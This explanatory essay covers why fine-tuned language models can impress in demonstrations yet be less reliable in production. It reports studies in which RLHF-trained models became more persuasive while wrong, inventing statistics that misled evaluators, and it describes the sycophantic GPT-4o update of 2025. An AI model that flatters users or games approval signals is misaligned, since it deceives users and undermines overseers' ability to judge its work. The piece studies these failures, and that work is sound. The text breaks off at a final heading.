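# Why demonstration quality and production reliability can diverge for fine-tuned language models

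## What a demonstration measures and what production demands

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples or rewards to change how it behaves, for example to make it follow instructions, fit one company's business, or adopt a more helpful manner. A fine-tuned model can impress the people who decide on its release and still make more errors in everyday use than the model it replaces, or make errors that are harder for users to notice.

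In a hypothetical example, a web shop fine-tunes its support assistant to be more helpful. Before launch, the product team writes twenty prompts about deliveries and refunds and compares the old and new versions' answers. The new answers are clearer and kinder, so the team releases the new version. Over the following weeks, complaints go up. One customer believes the return period is sixty days, when it is thirty. On day forty she asks where to send her parcel, and the assistant thanks her for her patience and gives her the address without correcting her. The team's comparison could not reveal this problem because none of the twenty prompts contained a false belief.

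Many real teams judge their products in a similar way. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes "vibe-testing", in which users write their own prompts and judge the answers by personal criteria. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners and found practices ranging from such informal checks to more systematic evaluation. They also cite a study of teams at Microsoft, which spent 76.6% of effort on manual testing. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed the builders of 86 deployed or pilot agents (systems in which a model uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks). Some 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, and 75% of teams used no formal benchmarks. Van der Maden and colleagues defend the informal checks as a necessary adaptation to systems whose output varies and whose qualities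 are hard to measure. This defence is fair for clarity or tone, which a reader can judge from the answer itself, but not for whether a refund rule is right, which the reader would have to look up.

A demonstration is a small set of chosen prompts and answers, judged by people who mostly do not check each answer against the truth. Production is everyday use by real users, whose prompts nobody has selected and whose outcomes depend on the answer being right. Reliability is how often a model gives a correct, usable answer across the prompts it meets in production and across repeated runs. This is close to the "consistent correct behavior over time" that the practitioners surveyed by Pan and colleagues ranked as their main development challenge. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use the word differently in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They measure consistency, robustness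 and predictability separately from the success rate, because a capable system can still be erratic. For a support assistant, the definition has to include correctness, since an assistant that gives the same wrong deadline every time is perfectly consistent. Such assistants are also a demanding case because, as Rabanser and colleagues explain, nobody reviews a customer-service chatbot's answers before they reach the customer, while a programmer usually reviews what a coding assistant proposes before it takes effect.

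### The usual order of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning normally happens in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats SFT as standard practice in language modelling and as preparation for later training. Preference training then moves the model towards answers that people prefer, or that a model that predicts their choices scores highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

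The clearest illustration is still the version that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This SFT set held about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which output a person would prefer. In the last step, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts and was trained to raise its score from the reward model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same order for updates to ChatGPT. A pretrained model goes through SFT on "ideal responses" and then reinforcement learning, which by then used reward signals from several sources.

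Both stages depend on human judgment. SFT can teach a model only what its example answers contain, while preference training rewards any answer the judges approve, even one they approve by mistake.

Most companies that put a model into a product don't fine-tune it themselves. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 70% prompted off-the-shelf models without changing the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The difference between demonstration quality and production reliability still matters to these companies, because the developer has already fine-tuned the model they prompt, and a new version can have a different style and pattern of errors.

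### Splitting the difference into three gaps

The distance between a good demonstration and a disappointing launch has several possible sources, and a little notation keeps them apart. For a prompt x, let a(x) be the chance that a judge approves the model's answer, and c(x) the chance that the answer is correct. Both are chances because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and because judges differ. Four averages follow:

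- A, the demonstration score: the mean of a(x) over the demonstration prompts
- C_demo: the mean of c(x) over the demonstration prompts
- C_prod: the mean of c(x) over the production prompts
- R_k, production reliability over k runs: the mean of c(x)^k over the production prompts

The last average uses the k-th power because a model that answers a prompt correctly with chance c does so k times in a row with chance c^k, if the runs are independent. Adding and subtracting the two middle averages gives an identity:

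A − R_k = (A − C_demo) + (C_demo − C_prod) + (C_prod − R_k)

The first bracket is the judgment gap, the second is the input gap, and the third is the repetition gap. These names are not established terms in the literature. The identity holds regardless of what causes the gaps.

The judgment gap compares approval with correctness on the same prompts. It equals the share of answers that are wrong but approved, minus the share that are right but rejected. The two kinds of mistake can cancel out, so a judgment gap of zero does not prove that the judges are good.

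The input gap is how much a model's accuracy falls from demonstration prompts to production prompts. It results from distribution shift, a difference between the kind of data a model was trained or tested on and the kind it later receives. The gap can be negative if a team tests mainly on hard cases.

The repetition gap is never negative, and its size depends on how the errors are spread across prompts. With k = 8, a model with 90% average accuracy gets all eight runs right on only 43% of prompts if every prompt has a 90% chance of a correct answer. If the model always succeeds on nine prompts in ten and always fails on the tenth, the figure stays at 90%. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of simulated customer service, introduced this all-runs success rate under the name pass^k, and current models still score much lower on it than on a single run. On 507 business tasks, *One Success Isn't Reliability*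 (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured 66.5% for Claude Opus 5 on a single run and 47.5% on all of twenty.

### A worked example

The numbers in this web shop example are invented. We assume k = 1, so the repetition gap is zero. The base model is the assistant before the shop fine-tuned it. On the demonstration prompts, the base and fine-tuned models are both 90% accurate, but fine-tuning has changed how the answers come across to a reader.

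| Invented figures | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on demonstration prompts | 90% | 90% |
| Right answers that judges approve | 95% | 98% |
| Wrong answers that judges approve | 40% | 70% |
| **Demonstration score** | **89.5%** | **95.2%** |
| Production accuracy, prompts with a mistaken belief or distress (one fifth) | 80% | 60% |
| Production accuracy, all other prompts | 90% | 90% |
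| **Production accuracy overall** | **88%** | **84%** |
| Judgment gap, in points | −0.5 | 5.2 |
| Input gap, in points | 2.0 | 6.0 |

The base model's demonstration score is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40, or 89.5%, and the tuned model's is 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.70, or 95.2%. The team sees a gain of nearly six points, although both models are 90% accurate on the demonstration prompts. In production, the tuned model is right on 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.90, or 84%, of the prompts, while the base model is right on 88%. The demonstration score is therefore higher than production accuracy by 1.5 points for the base model and 11.2 points for the tuned model.

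In one experiment with a small model, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that readers with three minutes per answer approved 70.2% of wrong answers after RLHF, up from 46.7% before (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*).

If customers approve answers at the same rates as the team did, unnoticed wrong answers rise from 4.8% of all answers (0.12 × 0.40) to 11.2% (0.16 × 0.70), while those that customers spot at once fall from 7.2% to 4.8%. (The 11.2% matches the tuned model's overstatement only by coincidence.) The new assistant may therefore look like an improvement in the first days after launch, even to someone who counts objections in the chat window. Complaints about the unnoticed errors come later, from customers who acted on the wrong answers.

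Ratings from production would not reveal the problem either. At these rates, customers approve 88.4% of the base model's answers and 93.5% of the tuned model's. Between demonstration and production, the tuned model's approval falls by less than two points while its accuracy falls by six. Someone has to check production answers against the shop's rules to see the input gap.

These figures are long-run averages, and luck also affects the result of a twenty-prompt test. A model that is right 90% of the time still has about a 12% chance of answering all twenty correctly; at 95% the chance is about 36%. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla for five years, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that a demo which works 90% of the time is "just the first nine", and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes the same amount of work. He has the least trust in demos prepared only to be shown.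 He was drawing on self-driving, where failures do far more harm than a misdirected parcel, and he grants that failures are less serious in many other tasks. But in any field, twenty prompts are too few to distinguish a model that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 99% of the time.

### When fine-tuning improves both

The identity allows the demonstration score and production reliability to rise together, and fine-tuning often improves both. Early evidence from GPT-3 is strong. Ouyang and colleagues tested their tuned model, InstructGPT, on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. Labelers preferred its outputs to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should draw only on the supplied text, such as summaries, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

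Two features of that experiment favoured the result. First, GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, so it had a great deal to gain, whereas a company that starts from a present-day assistant already has much of that gain. Second, most of the training prompts came from people using OpenAI's own models, which kept the training data close to the use that the researchers tested. This match mattered, since the models that Ouyang and colleagues made by fine-tuning GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks won only 26.8% and 29.8% of comparisons with their SFT model, while InstructGPT won 73.4%. InstructGPT's training also lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, until the researchers mixed some of the original kind of training back in.

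The opposite outcome has also happened, at a company whose checks were far more elaborate than twenty prompts. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it had become noticeably more sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering users at the expense of accuracy. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other signals were positive. The episode is evidence that approval can mislead a careful developer about a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about error rates, because OpenAI did not report a measured fall in accuracy.

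A model with a wider gap between its demonstration score and its production accuracy can still be the better product. Suppose the web shop's tuned model had been right on 94% of demonstration prompts and 90% of production prompts, with the same approval rates as before. Its demonstration score would be 96.3%, which overstates its production accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 1.5 points for the base model. Customers would still get more correct answers than they would from the base model, which is right 88% of the time in production.

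## How training on human approval rewards answers that look right

Preference training rewards the answers that judges approve, including wrong answers whose errors the judges miss. This can widen the judgment gap even when everyone follows the procedure correctly.

### From a choice between two answers to a training target

A person reads two answers, A and B, to a prompt x and picks the one they prefer. The developer collects thousands of these choices, usually from paid annotators and sometimes from the product's users.

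The developer then fits a reward model to the choices. The usual tool is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. The reward model gives every answer a score r, and the formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The developer fits the model by adjusting its weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities. A high score means that judges would probably pick the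 answer over a lower-scoring one, and it reflects truth only as far as their choices do.

In the last step, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the language model to raise its score on new prompts. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β × (distance of the tuned model from the starting model)

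where y is the model's answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. No person reads the answers at this stage.

Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time rates it as correct, and what score the reward model gives it. Training raises the score directly. It raises the person's rating only as far as the reward model predicts such ratings accurately, and it raises correctness only as far as people can recognise it.

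### When style is the cheaper way to a higher score

A small invented model makes the problem concrete. Suppose that answers differ in only two features: c, the chance that the answer is correct, and s, its polish. The reward model's score is

r = w_c × c + w_s × s

and the two weights come from the judges' choices. Suppose that a judge checks the facts in a share q of all pairs. A judge who checks picks the correct answer if only one is correct. A judge who doesn't check goes by polish, and tosses a coin if both answers are equally polished.

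When one of two equally polished answers is correct, it wins with a chance of q + (1 − q)/2, or (1 + q)/2. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a weight of w_c = ln((1 + q)/(1 − q)). The weight on polish comes from pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong, where checking cannot settle the choice. If one extra unit of polish wins 60% of these pairs, then w_s = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, whatever the value of q. (Simply adding the two terms is an approximation for mixed pairs, but with these numbers it is within three percentage points.)

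Accuracy is also usually harder to improve than polish. To be right more often, a model has to know more or work more carefully, while polish only requires different wording. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model is 5 × (gain in accuracy, c)² + ½ × (gain in polish, s)², the best trade-off is a gain in accuracy of w_c/10 and a gain in polish of w_s.

| Invented figures | Judges check 80% of pairs | Judges check 10% of pairs |
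|---|---|---|
| Chance that a correct answer beats an equally polished wrong one | 90% | 55% |
| Weight on correctness | 2.20 | 0.20 |
| Weight on polish | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Gain in accuracy from training | 22 points | 2 points |
| Gain in polish from training | 0.41 units | 0.41 units |
| Share of the rise in score that comes from polish | 25% | 98% |

The score goes up in both columns, so a developer who watches only the score would think both runs had worked. Collecting more comparisons from the same judges would make the estimated weights more precise, but the weight on correctness would stay at 0.20 because that is how much weight the judges give it.

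Training on human approval can even reduce accuracy. Suppose the model starts adding invented statistics, which make an answer half a unit more polished but ten percentage points less likely to be correct. If judges check 80% of pairs, this change lowers the score by 0.02 and training discourages it, but if they check only 10%, it raises the score by 0.18 and training encourages it. For questions about deadlines in the web shop, the right-hand column applies to a judge who never opens the returns policy.

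### What judges reward

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) estimated how much different kinds of error lower the overall scores people give to texts. Crowdworkers (people paid per task online) marked errors in 900 texts, mostly written by language models, and other crowdworkers gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. A refusal to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors, and errors in reproducing information from the prompt, lowered it much less.

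In a further experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to answer either cautiously and with uncertainty or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers did not see these instructions. The researchers checked 300 of the examples themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table leaves out refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
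|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many errors as the researchers did when the model had no instruction on tone, and less than a tenth as many when it wrote assertively. They reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which actually contained the most, even though their instructions asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, too little to pay for much checking.

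The researchers knew the hypothesis, and they concede that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain their lower true error rate. But neither point explains why the crowdworkers' error counts moved in the opposite direction to the researchers'.

Assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. A reward model fitted to such scores would give assertive answers higher rewards than hedged ones. Hosking and colleagues found a hint of this in Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained with RLHF, which was more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. They call the evidence preliminary because the models differed in more than their use of RLHF.

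A model can also win approval by agreeing with the user. Hosking and colleagues cite work by Mrinank Sharma's team, also from 2023, which found that optimising a model for human preferences can make it sycophantic at the expense of truthfulness. Wen and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that people approve of flawed answers that are sycophantic. They add, as a limitation, that when Sharma's team studied whether a model could mislead people, the team prompted the model to deceive them. The work is therefore better evidence about what people like than about what ordinary training does.

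The best current evidence on presentation comes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 of these votes on 116 models. It rated each model with the Bradley-Terry formula, adding a term for every measurable difference in presentation between the two answers. This method is called style control. LMArena, a larger voting site, used an earlier version in 2024, and Compar:IA now applies style control to its ranking by default.

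The researchers compared answers that differed by one standard deviation in a single feature, controlling for the other features and for which model wrote each answer. More bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, a more varied vocabulary with 16.8%, and greater length with 8.3%. These effects are modest, since 11% higher odds mean winning 52.6% of otherwise even contests. But they add up across a whole ranking, and the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the live website in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

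Zilinskas and colleagues warn that formatting may be part of real quality, so the raw ranking did not necessarily reward mere decoration. Headings and bold type can help a reader find the important part of an answer, and a better model may organise its answers better. If style control removed only bias, the adjusted ranking should agree more closely than the raw one with tests of ability that do not depend on votes. The researchers checked this against seven such tests, and adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the agreement on every one. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703. None of the differences was statistically clear, so the comparison does not establish that either ranking is better. Establishing that would take an experiment that varies the formatting at random and keeps the content fixed.

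More bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single exchange, and 3.1% higher odds when they voted after several. Users decide whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways. But the result would make sense if visible structure matters most when a judge has little other information, as in a demonstration made up of single answers.

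A developer could apply the same correction to a reward model by fitting it with separate terms for style and leaving those terms out of the score used in training. In the invented example above, this would remove the incentive to add polish. It would also remove a useful signal if some of the polish helped readers. The weight on correctness would stay at 0.20 because the correction can't make up for judges who don't check facts, so accuracy would still improve by only two points.

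### The dispute over whether RLHF teaches models to mislead

Judges' weaknesses matter for training only if a model learns to exploit them. Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens by taking two small models that had already gone through SFT and training them further with PPO on tasks with known right answers.

The first task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about stories that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues ran this experiment with two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on such arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena.

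The second task was programming, using problems from the APPS collection. The researchers had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, people had judged each program by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest APPS tests. This substitute matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63).

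Thirty-five freelancers then judged the QuALITY answers, with the full story available and three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes per program and the option to run their own tests. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted as right.

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS programming |
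|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| All mistaken verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 percentage points on APPS. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

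After RLHF, the wrong answers were harder to catch. Carelessness does not explain the change, since the freelancers used their full three minutes before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The programs became less readable, with fewer helper functions, so the students relied more on their own tests. One faulty program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the collection. The earlier model's faulty program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the collection's tests but often failed the first test a student tried.

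Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and ended up disputing it. When they ran the published code for QuALITY with the general reward, the trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The code cut each story to 482 tokens before passing it to the model. Using GPT-4o as a judge, the researchers estimated that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models received none of the story, so they had little basis for scoring an argument except how plausible it sounded.

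In terms of the two-feature example, the missing story pushes q towards zero and the cut makes correctness nearly impossible to improve, so the model can do little except become more persuasive. Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in training, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

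The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. A reward model that was not given the story was meant to imitate people who lack the time to check a long article. The researchers had not asked the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. They added that cutting long inputs is common in the software many companies use, even if the largest laboratories can avoid it. They still regard the misleading behaviour as unintended, but grant that intention is a matter of degree.

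The reply is partly convincing. Even with the story in front of them, the freelancers were wrong in 41–43% of their verdicts before RLHF. Under the assumptions of the two-feature example, people would have that error rate if they checked about one answer in six and guessed the rest. Using a reward model that cannot check anything therefore exaggerates a weakness that human evaluators already have. Cutting the stories is harder to defend, because a company that wants correct answers about its documents would not normally train a model on questions whose answers it had removed. The paper also does not describe either choice clearly. A table in its appendix omits the story from the reward models' inputs, but it also omits the story from the language model's inputs, so readers could not have known what was actually missing.

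The re-examination has limits too. It covers only one of the three settings, and the 24.1-point figure comes from a different one. It involved no human evaluators, so it does not show whether the repaired model's remaining errors were harder to notice. It also changed several things at once. When the critics kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They say that reward hacking still disappeared, because they define it as a rising score with falling accuracy. But Wen and colleagues had claimed only that approval rises without a matching rise in correctness, which is compatible with a rising score and flat accuracy. Only a new test with human judges could settle whether their claim held in this case.

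The criticism weakens the programming result less. The critics found that the experiment cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read, but they did not repeat the experiment without these limits. However, the reward was a rule the researchers wrote, so the result provides little evidence about reward models fitted to human choices.

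The experiment by Wen and colleagues is still good evidence that training against a reward that cannot detect errors makes wrong answers more convincing, though it doesn't reliably show how large the effect is in a well-built RLHF system. Their own control supports the same conclusion as the re-examination. When they rewarded correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less. A team can apply this by checking whether its reward model, or the people whose choices that model imitates, had access to the facts needed to judge each answer.

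### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They write that this has already happened in products, where companies trained models on feedback from users instead of annotators. OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o shows how this can happen.

OpenAI explained in its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. According to its follow-up post, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI defended this signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but said the changes had weakened the influence of the main reward signal, "which had been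 holding sycophancy in check".

This can happen without anyone altering the main signal. When training adds up several rewards, a new term that favours agreement can outweigh an existing term that penalises it. The thumbs data were one of several changes, alongside improvements to memory and fresher training data. OpenAI's early assessment, quoted in Willison (2025), was that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they may have shifted the model towards agreement. Testing each change separately would not have revealed such a combined effect.

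According to OpenAI, the model did more than compliment users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The offline evaluations had missed this. Users had reacted favourably in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users. But these tests were not an independent check, because they measured users' approval and the company had already trained the model on users' approval.

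The expert testers who felt that something was off came closest to finding the problem. OpenAI calls their sessions "vibe checks" and uses them to find issues that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss. But according to the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, testers had been told to focus on tone and style and were not explicitly told to look for sycophancy. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to refine its training techniques and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to steer the model away from sycophancy.

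User feedback has advantages and drawbacks compared with annotators' judgments. Users know their own problems better than annotators do, and they can report at once when code fails to run. But they also rate answers about their own beliefs and plans, so agreement is more likely to please them. They usually rate an answer before they know how things turn out. The web shop's customer, who was thanked for her patience and given an address on day forty, would probably have pressed thumbs-up. She would have learned about the thirty-day limit only after the shop had received her parcel, when her approval could already have been in the training data.

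## Why a caring tone is taken as a sign of careful work

The web shop's customer, thanked for her patience on day forty, had good reason to feel well treated, but she had no evidence that the assistant had consulted the returns policy. The English word "care" can mean either concern, which is attention to a person's feelings, or diligence, which is the effort to make sure an answer is right.

A reader can see concern in the wording of a reply but often can't tell from it whether the writer checked the answer. The reader has to guess from other signs, and concern is a reasonable one when the writer is a person. A shop clerk who cares about a customer is more likely to look up the rule, because the same motive produces both the kind words and the extra effort.

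A warm tone should reassure a reader only to the extent that right answers are more likely than wrong ones to sound warm. Suppose clerks answer 75% of questions correctly, or odds of 3 to 1, and their right answers are twice as likely as their wrong ones to sound warm. The odds that a warm answer is right are then 6 to 1, or 86%. Now suppose an AI assistant is also right 75% of the time, but its developer has fine-tuned it to sound warm in every answer. Its tone carries no information about whether an answer is right, so a warm answer is still right only 75% of the time. A customer who judges the assistant's warm answers as she would a clerk's overestimates their accuracy by 11 percentage points.

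### Warmth and competence

The stereotype content model in social psychology holds that people judge others mainly on warmth, or whether they seem to mean well, and competence, or whether they seem able to do what they intend. Diligence draws on both, since checking an answer takes the will to make the effort and the ability to do it properly. A warm tone therefore directly supports the inference that someone was willing to make the effort, which is half of what diligence requires.

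The model does not predict that warmth makes someone look competent. Many stereotypes are mixed, such as that of old people as kind but not very capable. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people who seem warmer tend to seem less competent. If readers judged AI systems the same way, a kind tone might make them more suspicious of an answer.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with a trivia game. Fifty people saw questions and the opening words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I believe it's...", but never the answer. They could rely on the agent, which won or lost them points, or say they would look the answer up later, which scored zero. Each person played with two agents that were identical except that one began about half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!"

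On average, the greetings raised ratings of the agent's warmth by 33% and of its competence by 8%, but reliance rose by only 1.7%. "I'm here to help" made the agent seem 26% warmer but had almost no effect on reliance.

The researchers also grouped participants by how much their impressions of the agent had changed. Reliance differed by 30% between groups with different views of its competence, and perceived competence explained reliance better than perceived warmth did. This is a correlation, and people who had decided to rely on the agent may have rated it more highly for that reason. The experiment is also old for the field, with phrases collected from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. It supports a modest version of the claim, which is that a friendly opening makes an agent look somewhat more capable but changes few decisions by itself.

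### How readers rate compassionate and sycophantic replies

Current models can write much stronger signs of concern than a greeting, and readers often find them more convincing than those written by trained people. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants in total. Participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from a person and one from GPT-4. They rated each reply's compassion on a five-point scale and chose the one that addressed the experience better.

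In the third experiment, the human replies came from volunteers trained to answer a crisis hotline in Toronto. The 247 participants rated the AI replies 4.08 for compassion on average, and the volunteers' replies 3.47. They preferred the AI reply in 74% of pairs when they did not know who had written each reply, and still preferred it in 62% when they did.

The accounts described personal experiences and contained no factual questions, so there was no correct answer against which to check the replies. Ovsyannikova and colleagues measured perceived concern and nothing about diligence. Their result shows that a model can produce convincing signs of concern in any reply, including one that contains a mistake.

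Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, came closer to measuring diligence, because they asked readers how conscientious a chatbot seemed. In two of their studies, with 291 and 295 participants, each person read a conversation between a user and a chatbot that the researchers had instructed either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. The readers' ratings separated three aspects of sycophancy:

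- uncritical agreement, such as never questioning the user's assumptions
- obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery
- excitement about the conversation

The table gives the correlation of each aspect with other impressions of the chatbot, in the two studies in turn.

| Impression of the chatbot | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.09, −0.06 | 0.45, 0.45 |
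| Conscientiousness | −0.02, 0.04 | −0.22, −0.25 | 0.30, 0.21 |
| Quality of information | −0.08, 0.00 | −0.27, −0.33 | 0.26, 0.26 |
| Trust | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.26, −0.34 | 0.24, 0.25 |

Readers who noticed flattery trusted the chatbot less and thought its information was worse, so they have some defense against sycophancy. But chatbots that seemed enthusiastic also seemed more conscientious and better informed. The correlations are modest and may partly come from readers who liked a chatbot and rated it highly on everything.

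The figures for uncritical agreement are the most relevant to the web shop. A chatbot that never questioned the user seemed more empathetic and no less conscientious than one that did. Rehani and colleagues describe earlier work in which Cheng's team (2025) listed five sycophantic behaviours, including accepting a user's possibly flawed assumptions, and found all five more often in models' replies than in people's. The shop's assistant accepted such an assumption when it gave out the return address without mentioning the deadline. Going by the table, this omission would not make the assistant look careless.

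These readers were judging other people's conversations. Recipients may be easier to please, as the A/B tests of OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update suggest.

### Whether readers notice the errors anyway

A misleading tone can do harm when readers don't know the subject well, because they mostly can't recognise a wrong answer by its content.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had GPT-3 answer 150 medical questions from an online health service. Four physicians rated the accuracy of its answers, and the researchers sorted the answers into a high-accuracy group (56%) and a low-accuracy group (44%). In one experiment, 96 people without medical expertise each read ten questions with answers from these two groups or from doctors on the service, without knowing who had written which answer. *NEJM AI* published a version of the study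 in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Ease of understanding, out of 5 | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Participants accepted 87% of the answers that physicians had doubted, only eight percentage points below the rate for answers physicians had approved. They also said they would be about as likely to follow the doubtful advice as advice from doctors.

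Not all of the "low accuracy" answers were plainly wrong, because the label covered any answer that most of the physicians had rated "maybe" or worse. The physicians also knew that an AI had written them. When other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy, so the first group may have been too harsh. The study also doesn't test tone, because the three kinds of answer did not differ significantly in length or in how positive their wording was. The clearest difference was that readers found the AI answers easier to understand. The researchers print five of the doctors' answers, and one is full of typing errors.

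A different experiment, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), isolated the effect of explanation length. Three models answered exam and trivia questions, then explained their answers at three lengths, from a bare statement of about nine words to a long version with a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. In this part of the study, 179 people estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

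Participants were more confident when the explanation was longer, but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a right and a wrong answer picked at random, participants had more confidence in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with bare statements, where guessing would give 50%. The models' own internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, participants could also overrule the model. When they did, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time.

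Readers may take a kind phrase as a sign of concern and a long explanation as a sign of diligence, because length looks like the product of work. In this experiment, the explanation was not evidence of diligence, because the model's answer was fixed before it wrote the explanation. Warm replies also tend to be longer, since sympathy and reassurance take up words. A comparison of a warm and a neutral reply therefore has to keep their lengths similar, or it may measure the effect of length.

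### How often users visibly check

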